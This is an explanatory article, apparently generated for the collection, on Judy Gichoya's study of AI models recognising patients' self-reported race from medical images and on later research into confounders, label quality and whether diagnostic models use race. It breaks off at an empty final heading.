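# Judy Gichoya's race-recognition study: its influence on medical AI fairness research and the criticisms of it

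## What did Gichoya and her colleagues find?

Judy Wawira Gichoya is an interventional radiologist and health informatician at Emory University in Atlanta, where she is an associate professor and co-directs a healthcare AI laboratory. Her work centres on using data science to study health equity, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Judy Wawira Gichoya, MD, MS*. In May 2022 she and 22 co-authors published *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), which showed that standard AI models can predict from an X-ray, a CT scan or a mammogram whether a patient identifies as Black, White or, in the chest X-rays, Asian.

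Radiologists have no known way of telling a patient's race from a scan. Most of them had assumed, without much discussion, that race has nothing to do with reading scans, and regulators were already clearing AI products that work from scans alone. The team treated race as a social, political and legal category, distinct from genetic ancestry, and used patients' self-reported race. They released a first version of the work in July 2021 as a preprint, a paper released before peer review. That version, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), lists the same team in alphabetical order.

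### Classifiers, AUC and outside tests

The models in the study are image classifiers, neural networks that take in the pixels of an image and output a score for each category. A neural network is in effect a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. To train one, researchers feed it thousands of images labeled with the correct category and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch so that the correct category scores higher. Researchers don't specify which features the network should use. Gichoya's team took existing networks already trained to sort everyday photographs and trained them further on scans labeled by race.

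They then scored the models by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.0. AUC measures ranking and involves no cut-off, so an AUC of 0.97 does not mean that the model names the right race for 97 per cent of patients. It also does not depend on how common a group is, which is useful because Black patients make up 5 per cent of one dataset and 72 per cent of another.

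The source of the test images matters a good deal. In an internal test, researchers test the model on patients they held back from the training dataset. A model can do well there by relying on local details, such as the make of scanner in one clinic or the lettering a technician places in the corner of the film. An external test uses images from a different institution, where those details should no longer help.

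### The earlier result on missed disease

The team's question came out of earlier work by some of its members. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained disease classifiers on three public American collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health. They also trained on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. Average AUC for the disease labels ranged from 0.805 to 0.859, which was at or near the best results then available.

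Besides diseases, the models predicted a label called "no finding", meaning that none of the listed diseases is present. If a model puts that label on an ill patient, a hospital that uses the model to sort its queue will send the patient to the back. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues called this error underdiagnosis and measured it separately for each group s, as the false-positive rate of the "no finding" label:

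underdiagnosis rate of s = P(model predicts "no finding" | patient is in s and has a finding)

In MIMIC-CXR, the models more often called ill patients healthy if they were women, Black or Hispanic, under 20, or on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The rate was often even higher for patients in two of these groups. The opposite error, calling a healthy patient ill, was mostly less common in the same groups, so the models were leaning towards "healthy" for these patients rather than just making more errors of both kinds. Only MIMIC-CXR came with race data, and only for patients who had been in intensive care, so the evidence on race is narrower than the image count suggests. In the NIH images, the rate was instead highest for men and people over 80, though the collection included very few people over 80.

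These models received only the image, not the patient's race, sex or insurance status. One possible explanation for the gaps was that the models could recognise race from the image, and Gichoya's team tested whether that was possible.

The unequal error rates have other possible explanations. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) pointed out that the groups differ in age and in how often they are ill. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7 per cent of white women and 9 per cent of Black women over 40, compared with 15 and 21 per cent of those under 40. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used a single cut-off for everyone, which will produce unequal error rates when groups differ this much, even if the link between image and disease is the same in all of them.

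Their other objection is harder to answer. The labels used to train and test the models came from software that reads radiologists' reports. If radiologists had been missing disease in Black patients, both sets of labels would contain the same misses. A model that copied those misses could then look fair, while one that caught the missed disease would look biased. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels might carry clinical bias, but held that a higher miss rate harms the group concerned whatever its cause. That seems right for patients. But the 2021 study gave Gichoya's team little more than a hypothesis about mechanism, because differences in age and illness could produce such gaps even if no model recognised race. The measure has stayed in use. In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues (2025), including Gichoya, applied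 it to 1,304,022 chest X-rays and three foundation models, which are models pretrained on a large body of data for reuse in many tasks.

### Race prediction in nine datasets

The 2022 study drew on nine datasets. Three were large chest X-ray collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory, each with more than 220,000 images), three held chest CT scans, and the others held mammograms, hand X-rays and side views of the neck. The team left out Hispanic patients, because the datasets recorded that category in different ways, and Native American patients, because there were too few. The AUCs that Gichoya and colleagues obtained were these:

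| Type of image | Unseen patients, same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT (whole scan) | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammogram (whole study) | 0.81 | no test |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | no test |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 | no test |

The abstract lists slightly different ranges as external results, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for CT and 0.81 for mammography. The highest X-ray and CT figures come from internal tests, and the mammography figure is based only on Emory's patients. This hardly matters for chest X-rays, because the weakest external result was 0.91, for Asian patients at Emory, and every model trained at one of the three hospitals worked at the other two. The CT result is less secure because the model was based on only 512 patients, and the team improved its performance considerably by averaging over all the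 slices of a scan. On single slices, the external AUCs were 0.80 and 0.83.

The models also worked at other hospitals, so the quirks of any one hospital can't be the main explanation, though a habit that American hospitals share still could be. The team argued against this by noting that models trained on images from a single type of equipment, or a single hospital site, still predicted race well, and that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same rooms and procedures, presumably regardless of race.

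An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues had been less successful, reaching an AUC of only 0.66 for race on chest X-rays from 1,296 patients. Jabbour's group had trained a network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then retrained only its last layers on their own images. Gichoya and colleagues suspected that this method explained the lower AUC, but they could not check because they had no access to those images.

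### Tests of single explanations

A confounder here is something that differs between racial groups and also shows in the image, so a model could use it to predict race. Obvious candidates are body weight, breast density, bone density and the mix of diseases. The team tried to predict race from such candidates alone, and also tested whether the image model still worked when they held a candidate roughly constant.

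Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while the image models still scored 0.92 to 0.99 within separate weight bands. Breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 with age added, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms. The 14 disease labels supplied with the chest X-rays reached at most 0.61. When the team looked only at X-rays labelled "no finding", which should have removed differences in recorded disease, the image models' AUC stayed between 0.91 and 0.95.

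To test whether the models relied on bone density, they clipped the brightest pixels at 60 per cent intensity, which reduces contrast in the bones. The AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95, though they acknowledged that they could not check how much bone remained visible. They also compared age groups, reasoning that if models detect the effects of a lifetime of worse conditions, those effects should be clearer in older people, but they did not find this pattern.

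Age, sex, disease and body build might predict race better together than separately, so the team also combined them in one model. It reached an AUC of 0.65, while the image models exceeded 0.95 on the same Emory patients.

These tests rule out the idea that a model simply infers race from a patient's weight or diagnosis, but they cover confounders only as the hospital recorded them. Body-mass index, for example, is a single number, while an X-ray shows where on the body the weight sits. Gichoya and colleagues allowed that a combination of features could be partly responsible, and *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound, gives that possibility much more weight. One result in the 2022 article also fits poorly with the rest. A model trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with equal disease distribution had an AUC of 0.75, well below the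 usual 0.94 or more. Disease may matter more than the label test suggested, or balancing the data may have left fewer images to learn from. The article reports the figure but leaves the details of the experiment to its supplement.

### Tests on degraded images

The last group of experiments, nearly all on MIMIC-CXR, looked for a particular part of the image that contained the information about race. Such a part might exist even if that information could not be traced to a known trait, and someone could then remove it.

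The team first tested whether the models relied on broad shapes or fine detail. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, with slow waves carrying the broad shapes and fast waves carrying the edges and fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves, and a high-pass filter keeps the fast ones. Models that relied on body shape alone should fail after high-pass filtering, and models that relied on texture alone should fail after low-pass filtering. The models withstood both kinds of filtering until it became severe. More surprisingly, models trained on high-pass images kept a high AUC even after every recognisable structure had gone and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray.

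Shrinking the images had a more gradual effect. The AUC stayed over 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels and above. At 4 by 4, when the image is just sixteen grey squares, the preprint's supplement still reports an AUC of 0.63 to 0.66, about the same as with the combined patient records.

The team also tested which parts of the image revealed race by dividing each X-ray into a three-by-three grid. Blanking any one cell made almost no difference, which rules out the lettering in the corner as the source. Using only one cell often worked too. In the preprint's results for distinguishing White patients from the rest, single cells scored 0.87 or 0.88 in the top row and 0.81 or 0.82 in the middle row, compared with about 0.91 when one cell was missing. The bottom row did worse, falling to 0.60 in the centre, so the claim that one ninth of the image is enough holds for the upper chest but not the lower. Images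 of the lungs alone scored 0.68 to 0.74 and images with the lungs removed scored 0.85 to 0.87, both below the full image.

Blurring the images lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, and adding noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80, which are larger effects than some accounts of the study suggest. Emory University's announcement of the results, for example, said that fuzzy images made no significant difference. The team altered only the test images, so part of the drop may have occurred because the model had never been trained on blurred or noisy ones.

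Together, the experiments suggest that the information is redundant, because enough remains elsewhere when it is removed from one place, but they do not identify what the information is. Gichoya told Endovascular Today's *An Interview With Judy Wawira Gichoya, MD, MS, FSIIM* (2024) that the reason for these "hidden signals" was still unknown.

### The team's conclusions, and what changed in review

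Gichoya and colleagues wrote that the ability to predict race is "itself not the issue of importance". They worried that a diagnostic model might rely on race and make more errors for one group, and that a radiologist checking its work would be unable to tell.

One common proposal for preventing this is to make the model "colourblind" by removing the information that encodes race. The team thought this could be impossible in medical imaging because that information had been so hard to isolate. Their evidence is indirect, because they had filtered, shrunk, masked and blurred images but had not tried to train a model to discard race while keeping its skill at diagnosis.

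Gichoya and her colleagues recommended that developers audit a model's performance separately by race, sex and age. They also recommended that image datasets include self-reported race where possible, because developers can't audit by race without it. They urged developers, regulators and users to treat deep learning models for medical images with "extreme caution".

Gichoya and her colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparities in performance. A few lines later, they write that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race. None of the experiments they list tested this, but later work examined it directly, including an MIT study of "demographic shortcuts".

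Ridley reported in *Potential for racial bias raises concerns for radiology AI* that the main conclusions had survived several rounds of peer review. The wording became more cautious, however. In the preprint, AI could "trivially" predict race and the task was "not possible for human experts"; in the journal, models predict race "accurately" and the task is "generally not understood to be possible" for humans. Neither version lists an experiment in which radiologists tried. The headline figure for mammograms fell from 0.91 in the preprint to 0.81 in the journal. The journal version also added a combined test of age, sex, disease and body build, and comparisons of imaging equipment.

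The published paper's list of experiments leaves out one from the preprint. Banerjee and colleagues had trained a network to detect disease, without race labels, then frozen its internal features and trained only a new final layer to predict race from them. This frozen-feature test gave an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. No other experiment in either version looked for race information inside a model trained to detect disease.

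## What in the images reveals race, and what does the label measure?

Gichoya's team ruled out several things the models might have relied on, but could not identify what they did rely on. Some researchers have since argued that the models detect differences in age, sex and health between racial groups. Others have looked at how hospitals take the images. A separate argument is about what a "correct" prediction means when the race label is a category that patients choose from a form.

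### Age, sex and illness

In their preprint, Banerjee and colleagues suggested that ultrasound and MRI, which do not use X-rays, might help show how racial information gets into an image. Grant Duffy of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and colleagues tried ultrasound in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, published in December 2022. They used 433,469 ultrasound videos of the beating heart (echocardiograms) from Cedars-Sinai and 99,909 from Stanford.

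A network trained at Stanford predicted the race of other Stanford patients with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74. At Cedars-Sinai, its AUCs were 0.71 for Black patients, 0.66 for Asian patients and 0.63 for White patients. The method predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai, so it could detect a demographic trait that is clearly visible in the heart.

Duffy and colleagues then deliberately skewed the training data. They reduced the task to classifying patients as White or non-White and built training sets of equal size that varied in how strongly race was linked to sex. At a setting of 0.5, half of each racial group were men. At 0.8, 80 per cent of the White patients were men and 80 per cent of the non-White patients were women. At 1.0, every White patient was a man and every non-White patient was a woman, so a network could get every race label right by classifying patients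 by sex. The team did the same with age, dividing patients at 65.

Across these training sets, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. The highest value matched the network's score for predicting sex or age. When the team did the reverse, predicting sex or age while skewing the racial mix, the AUC changed little, staying between 0.80 and 0.84.

This shows that a network will use a confounder if the data contain one. It is weaker evidence about ordinary hospital data, which are much less skewed. At Cedars-Sinai, men made up 58.5 per cent of White patients and 54.1 per cent of Black patients, and matching the racial groups by sex lowered the AUC only from 0.59 to 0.57. The rise to 0.85 also implies that sex was correlated with race among the test patients, because a network that detects only sex would score 0.5 for race if each racial group had the same share of men.

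Illness is a more plausible explanation than sex. Duffy and colleagues predicted race from patients' diagnoses alone and got an AUC of 0.62, about the same as that of the network trained on Cedars-Sinai videos. For instance, 41 per cent of Black patients had chronic kidney disease, compared with 25 per cent of White patients. Many of the diagnosed conditions change how the heart looks on ultrasound, so illness could account for most of what the network detected.

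The same reasoning is harder to apply to chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues predicted race from age, sex, disease and body build together with an AUC of only 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 from the images. Duffy's group acknowledged that they could not extend their finding to other types of image.

Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, did run a version of the test on chest X-rays. They left the training data alone and skewed the test patients, from a set in which every White patient was a man and every non-White patient a woman to a set with the sexes the other way round. A network trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR had an AUC of about 0.93 at the first extreme and 0.87 at the second. With a similar skew by age, the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.85. (The abstract also gives a drop of 0.07 or 0.08 for every 10 per cent of skew, which would add up to far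 more than this and is presumably a misplaced decimal point.)

Bachina and colleagues concluded that race prediction "may primarily be mediated" by confounders, but their results suggest that age and sex, at least, are not the main explanation. A network that mainly detected sex would have done well at one extreme and worse than chance at the other, and this one still scored 0.87. The experiment did not cover illness or body build. The best hint that illness matters in X-rays is still the AUC of 0.75 that Gichoya's team got after training on equal disease distributions, a test they added between the preprint and the journal version.

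Two earlier X-ray studies had also found little or no racial information. In one, cited in the preprint, a model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays could not identify patients' race. In the other, the chest X-ray study by Jabbour and colleagues, the AUC was 0.66. That study had so few patients that the confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.79, so the true figure could be much higher, though still below the 0.91 or more that Gichoya's team got in their main chest X-ray tests. Gichoya and colleagues suspected that the low AUC came from mismatched labels across the datasets Jabbour's group combined. It may have more to do with Jabbour's group retraining only the last layers of their model, since the preprint's frozen-feature test worked in much the same way and also gave lower AUCs than training a whole network on race.

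Evidence from MRI may explain why echocardiograms, which show little besides the heart, reveal so little about race. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, networks could tell Black from White patients with very high accuracy from a single heart MRI image. They responded most strongly to areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin and image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images and fell when they cropped tightly around it.

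### How hospitals take the images

In the original study, models trained on a single type of machine or at a single hospital site still predicted race, which is some evidence against an explanation based on equipment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, said in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Hidden Racial Variables?* (2023) that such controls could miss differences in how staff take the images. Two imaging rooms in one hospital may have the same equipment, but their staff may have learned to position patients at different angles or use different exposure times. If the rooms serve different neighbourhoods, those habits will correlate with race.

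Zou also explained how such a cue could do harm. Patients of one race might mostly be scanned on machine A, while most of the lung disease in the training data comes from machine B. A network that associates machine B with disease would then tend to miss disease in patients scanned on machine A.

*Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, including Gichoya, 2023) examined pixel brightness in 298,827 frontal chest X-rays from Indiana University, Emory, the University of Minnesota and MIMIC-CXR. The team reduced each image to 255 numbers, the percentages of its pixels at each shade of grey from 1 to 255. These numbers don't record where anything is in the body, although a larger body still changes them.

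From these counts alone, the best model distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77. In the 2022 study, the average brightness of different tissues had given an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing, so the useful information seems to lie in the full spread of greys. However, the 0.77 comes from the pooled data, and the AUC was only 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the other hospitals together. Black patients account for 18 per cent of the MIMIC-CXR images and 40 per cent of the rest, so a model that merely recognised the greys typical of MIMIC-CXR would have an advantage in the pooled test. This may partly explain why the pooled AUC is higher.

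Burns and colleagues also tested machine settings. They took 72,188 X-rays from one model of machine at Emory, then held constant the voltage, which sets the beam's energy, and the exposure, which sets the amount of radiation. Networks given the full images distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.99 whether or not the settings varied. The same kind of network put patients in the right weight band only 48 per cent of the time, so race prediction probably does not work mainly through body-mass index. The brightness counts were also somewhat predictive under tight controls, with an AUC of 0.69 for Black against White among 5,718 X-rays of male inpatients aged 60 to 80, all taken on that model of machine at the same settings.

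These controls did not cover the direction of the beam. Technicians usually X-ray standing patients from behind and bedridden patients from the front, which makes the heart look larger. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites findings by other researchers that recording parameters such as view position contribute heavily to race detection. If Black patients more often reach hospital seriously ill, the view will differ by race in many hospitals, so testing a model at a second hospital would not expose the problem.

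View position can explain only a limited amount by itself. A feature with two values gives an AUC of 0.5 plus half the difference in its frequency between the groups. If 60 per cent of Black patients and 40 per cent of White patients had X-rays taken from the front, view position alone would give an AUC of 0.60.

### How weak clues add up

If the models combine many features, it takes surprisingly few weak ones to reach a high AUC. Take k features that are independent of each other and follow a bell curve in both groups, with the group averages d standard deviations apart on each. The best possible AUC is then

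AUC = Φ(d√(k/2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, which corresponds to a d of about 0.18. With about 170 features of that strength, the AUC would be 0.95.

The models could be recognizing race by combining many weak signals, with fat distribution, signs of past illness, posture and exposure each contributing a little. Real features overlap in the information they carry, so the models would need more of them than if they were independent, but a chest X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels in which to find them. This explanation would also fit the masking and filtering experiments, in which removing one source of information left plenty of others. Nobody has listed the features and shown that they together account for the observed AUC, so it is still only a possibility.

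### Race as a social category

Researchers debating confounding take the race label as given. Critics of the label point out, as Gichoya and colleagues did, that race is a social category. If so, it is odd to treat race as the correct label for an X-ray, and genetic ancestry might seem a better target.

The team replied that they were studying discrimination, and that discrimination follows social identity. A doctor or administrator who treats Black patients worse almost never knows their genetic ancestry. Self-reported race is therefore the relevant proxy, and an audit that grouped patients by ancestry could miss the people at risk.

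This is a good answer to the first objection, but a smaller problem remains. The team defines race by both how people identify themselves and how others see them, yet the datasets record only self-identification. A prejudiced clinician acts on what he or she sees. Self-identification presumably matches how others see the patient in most cases where patients call themselves Black or White, and less often for people of mixed background.

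### Differences in recording

A second objection is that racial categories change with place and time. In the Stanford HAI interview, Zou said that a person's race depends on the country and even the century, and that "Asian" on an American form covers people of both South Asian and East Asian descent. All the hospitals in the 2022 study were American, so staff and patients used roughly the same categories. Its external tests therefore show that the models work across American hospitals, but not what would happen in Britain or South Africa.

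The blog post *Non-Causal Inference*, from a research group that ran similar experiments on confounding, extends this argument. When the British government linked its census and health records, it found that some people had given different answers on different forms. Inconsistent race labels limit how well any model can score, so *Non-Causal Inference* treats an AUC of 0.99 as a sign of shortcuts.

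Inconsistent labels do limit how accurately a network can predict recorded race, but the limit applies to shortcuts as well. If a patient's recorded race is effectively random, a network cannot predict it from kidney disease any better than from bone structure. An exception would be a cue linked to the recording itself, such as a clinic whose clerks guess patients' race and whose scanner leaves a recognisable mark. Otherwise, a very high AUC mainly suggests that the labels in these hospitals were fairly consistent. The post gives no figure for inconsistency in American records. In MIMIC-CXR, Black patients are younger than White patients, with an average age of 54.5 compared with 62.5, contrary to the post's suggestion that Black patients tend to be older than others.

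Missing labels are a more concrete problem. Race was unknown for 28 per cent of patients in CheXpert, 15 per cent in MIMIC-CXR and 8 per cent in the Emory chest X-rays. In Duffy's data, the category "other" covered 17 per cent of patients at Stanford and 7 per cent at Cedars-Sinai. The reply about discrimination does not address this problem, because it holds only if the recorded race is the one the patient would report. In *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025) recommend that hospitals let patients report their own race and train staff to ask. They would also require developers of medical AI to disclose the source and quality of their demographic data.

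### The patients left out

Gichoya's team left out Hispanic and Native American patients for practical reasons and listed both exclusions as limitations. But the exclusions made the task simpler than the one a hospital would face, and they left the study with no results for some of the groups that an audit should protect.

In later work, Burns and colleagues included Hispanic patients in the group of "all others", and the full-image networks still identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.99. The result therefore holds in a more mixed population, but it does not show whether a network can recognise Hispanic patients, who may identify with any race.

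### The biological reading

The most sensitive objection is that people will take the result as evidence that races are distinct biological groups. Duffy and colleagues warned that careless discussion could send this "dangerous and false message", which had already led to several errors in medicine. Gichoya and colleagues also rejected the biological interpretation, citing research that finds more genetic variation within races than between them.

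The images must contain some physical differences, since a network can only work with what is in the image. Such differences are well known in some organs. Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias*, note that retinal pigmentation is associated with race, although race itself is a social construct. Gichoya's team tested bone density because earlier research had found average differences in it between Black and White Americans.

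An average physical difference between racial groups does not make those groups natural categories, and a model can reach a high AUC without any single trait that separates them. Physical differences also don't have to be inherited. Duffy's group attributed some racial differences in disease to structural racism, and kidney disease caused by poor access to care will change a scan just as kidney disease with a genetic cause will.

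The team's reply about discrimination explains why they chose self-reported race over ancestry, but not why a network can predict that label from a chest X-ray, so it cannot settle the biological question. A dataset with both self-reported race and genetic ancestry would help, because researchers could check which one a network's predictions match more closely in patients for whom the two differ.

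In *Implications of predicting race variables from medical images* (2023), Zou, Gichoya and two colleagues called race variables "crude simplistic categories" but saw a possible use for the predictions in monitoring health care disparities. In his interview, Zou said that where hospitals have no race data, researchers could use a model's predictions to check whether groups receive equal care. The model's errors would affect such a check, and patients who had not stated a race would be assigned one. *Weighing the benefits and risks of collecting race and ethnicity* (2025) gives a reason to be careful even with data that patients provide willingly, since demographic records can be misused in places with a history of persecution.

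## Does a model that can recognise race use it when diagnosing?

Seyyed-Kalantari's group had found that diagnostic models missed disease more often in Black patients, and Gichoya and colleagues suggested that race recognition was the cause. That explanation works only if a network trained to diagnose also picks up information about race, its diagnoses depend on that information, and this dependence causes the extra errors.

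Researchers say that a model encodes race when its internal features contain racial information. It uses race only if its diagnoses depend on that information. The networks in the 2022 article were trained with race labels, so its experiments establish only that the images contain racial information. The preprint's frozen-feature test also found this information inside a network trained to detect disease and another trained to recognise individual patients. From this, Banerjee and colleagues concluded that diagnostic models were likely to "incorporate these cues in their decision making", although the test measures only encoding.

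### What the frozen-feature test can show

Most layers of a diagnostic network turn the image into a list of numbers called features. DenseNet-121, a network that many of these studies use, produces 1,024 of them. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for the disease. The frozen-feature test keeps the features and replaces only the final layer.

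If h is the list of features, the disease score is w·h and the race score is v·h, where w and v are sets of weights. A positive result shows that some v can predict race from h. Whether the disease score varies with race depends on w, which the test discards.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, used coloured shapes to explain the problem. Imagine points on a graph, each blue or orange and each a cross or a circle. If colour depends only on a point's horizontal position and shape only on its vertical position, a network trained to predict colour needs only the horizontal position, from which shape can't be recovered. Now suppose colour changes across one diagonal of the graph and shape across the other. The network then needs both positions to predict colour, and a new final layer can read shape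 from them perfectly, even though knowing a point's shape doesn't help in guessing its colour. Finally, suppose nearly all the crosses are blue and nearly all the circles orange, so that sorting by colour also sorts by shape. The frozen-feature test is positive in both the second and third cases, but the colour predictions could depend on shape only in the third.

Glocker's team then ran the test on CheXpert, with features from four different networks. The AUCs for predicting race were these:

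| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs was not trained on X-rays, so it cannot have learned to connect race with disease. The network trained only on White patients had no racial differences to learn from. Both did about as well at recognising race as the ordinary disease network, and even random features retained considerable information about race. The preprint's result is therefore weak evidence that training on disease makes a network learn to recognise race. But Glocker's results are not evidence against models using race when diagnosing, because a final layer could use racial information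 wherever the features came from.

Glocker and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on whether a model uses race. They trained one network with three final layers, for disease, sex and race, all drawing on the same features. If race were informative about disease, training the network to recognise it might change how well the network detects disease. Detection barely changed, with the AUC staying within 0.01 of the ordinary network's for both "no finding" and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

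The ordinary network's features predicted race less well than those of the three-task network, with an AUC about 0.17 lower. This counts against the objection that the ordinary network already recognised race as well and so had nothing to gain. Plots of its features showed no grouping by race, although statistical tests found some differences, including a shift in the effusion scores of Black patients. The team concluded that it had no strong evidence that the models used race, and that its methods could have missed a weak link.

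### Gaps that come from the mix of patients

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker had argued earlier that differences in age and illness could produce the unequal errors without any use of race. Glocker's team also tested this argument by resampling patients in the test sets with replacement so that the racial groups matched in size, age and frequency of disease.

In CheXpert, the underdiagnosis rate was 23 per cent for Black patients and 20 per cent for White and Asian patients before matching, and 20 per cent for all three groups in the matched test set. In MIMIC-CXR, matching reduced the difference between Black and White patients from six percentage points to one. The original gaps had stayed almost the same when the network was trained on one hospital's data and tested on the other's, which also suggests that the gaps came more from the test patients than from what the network had learned.

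Matching did not remove the gap for pleural effusion. In CheXpert, the network detected 72 per cent of effusions in Black patients and 78 per cent in White patients, and its AUC was also lower for Black patients (0.85 compared with 0.87). In MIMIC-CXR, it again detected a smaller share of effusions in Black patients (80 per cent compared with 85), but it also raised fewer false alarms for them, and its AUC was slightly higher. Black patients in MIMIC-CXR received lower scores overall, but those scores were no worse at separating patients with effusions from those without.

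### Changing how strongly a model encodes race

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how strongly a diagnostic network encoded a patient characteristic, such as age, and measured the effect on fairness. They gave the network a second final layer that predicts the characteristic. During training, each final layer sends corrections back to the shared features. The team amplified the second layer's corrections to strengthen the encoding and reversed them to weaken it. They trained 125 networks for each task, at 25 settings.

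Brown and colleagues took a systematic change in fairness with encoding as a sign of a shortcut, meaning that the model exploits a correlation in its training data that has no clinical basis. But a model can have good reason to use a patient's characteristics. Sex, for example, is real evidence about breast cancer. They therefore counted an effect as a shortcut only if it made errors less equal between groups without considerably improving the diagnosis.

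Most of their experiments were about age. In the NIH chest X-rays, models that encoded age more strongly tended to detect effusion less equally, but the link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.22 (1 would mean that the two always rise together). The correlation rose to 0.67 when the team skewed the training data so that patients with effusion were about 11 years older than the rest, and it was no longer significant when the team balanced the ages.

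Some networks trained on skewed data encoded age about as well as some trained on balanced data, yet performance varied by an average of 47 per cent per decade of life in the skewed group and 1.6 per cent in the balanced one. How well a network encodes age is therefore a poor guide to whether it is fair. In a separate test on skin photographs, the model encoded age strongly and was much worse at spotting acne in older patients, but changing the encoding had no significant effect on that gap.

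The team tested race once, for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in Black and White patients in CheXpert. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have less equal errors between the two groups (a correlation of 0.47), and some networks were fairer than the ordinary one while detecting cardiomegaly just as well. This is probably the most direct evidence that a diagnostic model can use race, but it covers one disease at one hospital, and the method does not measure the size of the shortcut. Reversing the corrections may also remove features that correlate with race, such as body shape, and the model may have been using those instead.

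Reducing the racial information a model encodes does not always narrow the gap in diagnostic performance between racial groups. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen trained diagnostic networks on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert, after either cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs or blacking out everything outside the lungs. Cropping lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis, while the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068. Blacking out lowered the AUC for predicting race further, to 0.57, but the difference between groups was almost unchanged at 0.079 and diagnosis got worse.

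### Encoding and fairness across many models

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Gichoya co-authored, is the largest study. The team trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnostic labels, four patient characteristics (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. They used the frozen-feature test to measure how strongly the networks encoded these characteristics, and measured fairness by the gap in underdiagnosis between two groups.

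Networks that encoded a characteristic more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation for race and effusion was R = 0.71, and other combinations ranged from 0.59 (sex and pneumothorax, a collapsed lung) to 0.82 (age and "no finding"). These correlations are based on far fewer than 3,456 networks. The p-value given for race and effusion, 0.0000064, matches an R of 0.71 with about 30 networks, roughly the number that one training method produced for one label and one characteristic.

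In their abstract, Yang and colleagues "confirm" that medical imaging AI relies on demographic shortcuts, but in the main text they acknowledge that a model may encode a characteristic without using it. In its announcement, MIT said only that models "may be using" such shortcuts.

The team also tried training methods meant to remove shortcuts. Some give extra weight to the group with the worst results, while others penalise the network if the patient's group can be predicted from its features. Both kinds reduced the gaps on MIMIC-CXR with little loss of AUC, but fairer models often had less well calibrated risk scores. For example, a predicted risk of 30 per cent matched the true frequency of disease less closely in one group than in another.

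The improvement often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared each network's fairness on MIMIC-CXR with its fairness on five outside datasets combined. In five of the 16 combinations of label and characteristic, the networks that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were less fair on the outside datasets, and in three more, fairness in the two settings was only weakly related. On average, choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller fairness gaps on the outside datasets than choosing the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. This fits the idea that encoding demographic information does harm, but most of the evidence concerns age and sex, because CheXpert was the only outside dataset that recorded race.

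### Subtracting race from the features

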